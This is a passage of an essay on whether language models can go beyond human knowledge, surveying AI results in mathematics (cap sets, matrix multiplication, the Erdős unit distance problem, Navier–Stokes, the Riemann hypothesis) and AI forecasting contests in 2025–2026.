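The language model was a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. DeepMind didn't train it on the cap set problem, and reported that the choice of model mattered little as long as the model had learned from enough code. A text predictor with no reinforcement learning for the task therefore helped to produce a mathematical object that nobody had seen. But the checker discarded nearly everything the model wrote, so credit for the discovery belongs to the whole search process rather than to the model alone.

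AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, used newer Gemini models and could rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. On more than 50 mathematical problems whose solutions a program could score, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

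### Gold medals on problems already solved

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full written proofs, which are much harder to check automatically. According to Scientific American, school pupils from more than 100 countries get six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six. Each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

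About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and five got full marks, so the models matched very good contestants but did not beat the best. The people who set the problems already had solutions to all of them, so by the standard of collective human knowledge, the result is no different from a high score on GPQA.

It did show that models could write long proofs in ordinary language. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, DeepMind's silver-medal entry the year before had relied on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

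### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

A row of evenly spaced points has $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid has about $2n$, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. The grid does better if you count a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance equals one. At distance 5, for example, a point has neighbours 5 steps along a row or column, but also 3 steps across and 4 up, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. That makes 12 neighbours and about $6n$ pairs. The square root of 325 is better still, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways:

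$$325 = 1^2+18^2 = 6^2+17^2 = 10^2+15^2$$

Each of these gives eight neighbours, for a total of 24 neighbours and about $12n$ pairs.

By choosing the distance to suit the size of the grid, Erdős got

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra exponent, $C/\log\log n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than $n$ itself. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement of points, and most mathematicians believed him.

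OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. That is small, but it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so with enough points the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by as large a factor as you like.

The grid works because some numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. How many ways depends on how the number factorises in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. For example, 5 is prime in the ordinary integers but factorises in the Gaussian integers as $(2+i)(2-i)$. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To show that suitable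 systems exist, it used theory that number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for a question about points in the plane.

A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

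A language model has found an answer that no human had, since nobody knew the conjecture was false before the model's result.

### From one problem to hundreds

Discoveries then became much more frequent. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems. The model used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total to find these results.

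In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI proved that it need not. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that stretches and shrinks until its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

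OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger effort than the one in May. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once, exchanging messages, running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof 88 hours after the first copies started. Researchers gave them a good deal of direction, telling some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 copies solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to the rest and moved more copies to Navier–Stokes. They also passed the most useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean.

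Resolving the Navier–Stokes problem took about 130 billion output tokens. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. That agrees with the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this.

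On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results this time came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the results down further:

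| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Solved completely | 63% of the 372, about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete Lean proof by 10 October | 42% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 of the 372 |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 |
| Papers repaired | 14 |

Most of these results were general proofs, and only a small share were counterexamples. This matters because a model can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many candidates. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computation. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures makes the cost per result about 11 times higher, which is still very little for an open problem.

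One of the manuscripts concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model excluded them from the outer eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues write that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so here too the novelty was mainly in combining known ideas. Producing this proof required more than OpenAI's standard procedure.

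The rest followed in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. It came from a reasoning model working with an expert, whereas a commenter in 2022 had imagined a text predictor writing the proof.

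In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects that some would lead to practical uses if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372.

### Forecasts of real events

Mathematics is unusual in that a correct answer can be proved. Forecasting questions also have answers that nobody knows yet, but forecasters can't check their answers until the event happens.

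In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a contest with many entrants, the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Luck is a less convincing explanation when AI systems take both top places, but a comparison of teams is better evidence.

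Metaculus also runs one. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, then scores one team against the other by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

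The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. If the bots gave an event a 50% chance, a 20-point lead would mean that the professionals gave it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead would mean that they gave it 50.1%.

The bots have therefore caught up with a team of experts without passing it. The scores are consistent with forecasting skill levelling off at human level, but also with the bots being about to pull ahead. The gap was already about this small in spring 2026, so the bots gained little over the summer, but two rounds are too few to show whether progress has stopped or only paused.

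### Was it imitation?

Mathematicians had written for decades that the square grid was probably the best arrangement for the unit distance problem. They were mistaken, so a model that repeated the most common opinion would also have been wrong. Choosing the likeliest answer helped the chess models, but it would not have corrected a mistake so widely shared.

The proof looks more like what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge that no single person had. TensorFeed argues that training only on geometry would not have led a system to use this kind of number theory, and training only on number theory would not have led it to arrange points in a plane, but a model pretrained on both could connect them. This account of what pretraining contributed is plausible, but it was written after the fact, and some mathematicians also know both subjects.

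But knowing the ingredients is different from being able to combine them in a long, correct argument. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, a model trained only to predict text struggled to combine even two facts. The systems behind the discoveries had a lot more help:

| Result | RL training | Search and direction | Agents | How the answer was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set (FunSearch, 2023) | None for the task | Loop over about a million programs | One model, called repeatedly | A program, throughout the search |
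| Matrix multiplication (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | None for the task; the Gemini models had ordinary post-training | Loop over programs | Two models, called repeatedly | A program, throughout the search |
| Olympiad (OpenAI, July 2025) | Yes, amount undisclosed | Long reasoning | Undisclosed | Human graders, afterwards |
| Unit distance (May 2026) | Reasoning model, amount undisclosed | No scaffolding for searching through proofs | Undisclosed | Mathematicians, afterwards |
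| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | Undisclosed | Agents shared ideas; people redirected them | About 10,000 | Lean, afterwards |
| 372 problems (October 2026) | Undisclosed | Mostly one prompt | Mostly one | Lean for 42%, afterwards |

FunSearch needed a checker to guide its search at every step. By May 2026, a model could find a proof without a purpose-built search system, and people checked the proof only after it was finished. The model did the searching in its own chain of thought, and models learn to use a long chain of thought well largely through reinforcement learning.

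OpenAI hasn't described how it trained the model behind the September and October results. It says it had been training the model since 28 August and started using it on 1 September, when it was already better than anything the company had released. Four days is far too short to pretrain such a model from scratch, so this stage was probably further training of an existing model, most likely with RL.

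Pachocki nevertheless gives most of the credit to pretraining. In his view, the methods that developers add are mostly "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Overfeed.news reports that he links the start of the mathematical discoveries to a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

The timing partly supports him. OpenAI won its olympiad gold in July 2025, when the loss of its main base models had barely changed for two years, so RL and longer answers probably account for most of that achievement. But the hundreds of new theorems came only after the loss had begun to fall quickly, which would be odd if RL were enough by itself. Don't Worry About the Vase dates this improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.3.

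The discoveries could also have depended on more RL, since OpenAI was improving the base model and RL at the same time. The 0.76 figure describes the base model, but the system that wrote the proofs also included all the changes OpenAI made to that model afterwards. OpenAI has not published any attempt by the base model alone at these problems. The discoveries are therefore decisive evidence against the claim that every system built from a language model is limited to human level, but only suggestive evidence against the claim that base models are.

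They also weaken Silver and Sutton's argument about new theorems. The unit distance theorem was missing from the literature, but its proof used established theory throughout.

### Where experts are still ahead

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the unit distance result and others like it an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. These results are weak evidence of what AI can do in other kinds of work, because a mathematical problem fits in a prompt, needs no equipment, and often has an answer that a computer can check.

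OpenAI's models were proving theorems that no one had been able to prove, while its agents still failed at much ordinary technical work. According to OpenAI figures reported by Huxiu, the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. A competent professional would normally finish a task of that length, so the agents are still well behind, though they are catching up quickly.

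The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that the remaining gaps are in specialist know-how, pipelines and experiments. This could be because such work is hard to check. A laboratory experiment may take weeks to show whether a plan was good, so a model trained on the results would get rewards slowly. But people also seldom write know-how down, so a model that learns from text would be weak at it even if it were easy to check.

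Lean can verify that a mathematical proof is correct, but not that a reader can follow it or that it credits earlier work. OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, in effect admitting that the October papers fell short of what a good mathematician would write. This fits the view that models lag where checking is difficult.

Physical and spatial tasks fit this pattern less well. Epoch AI's IKEA test has an answer key, but even the best models did badly on it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated robot in ten tasks that a computer can score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Automatic scoring alone has not closed the gap, though it may close if developers use tasks like these for RL.

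Forecasting is an exception in the other direction, because bots have caught up with the professionals even though nobody can easily check a forecast when it is made. Developers can train them on past questions with known outcomes, so the bots do get feedback, though slowly. How hard answers are to check is therefore a fair guide to where models trail experts, with exceptions in both directions. Byrnes's restated claim is too vague to help decide which of these gaps will last.
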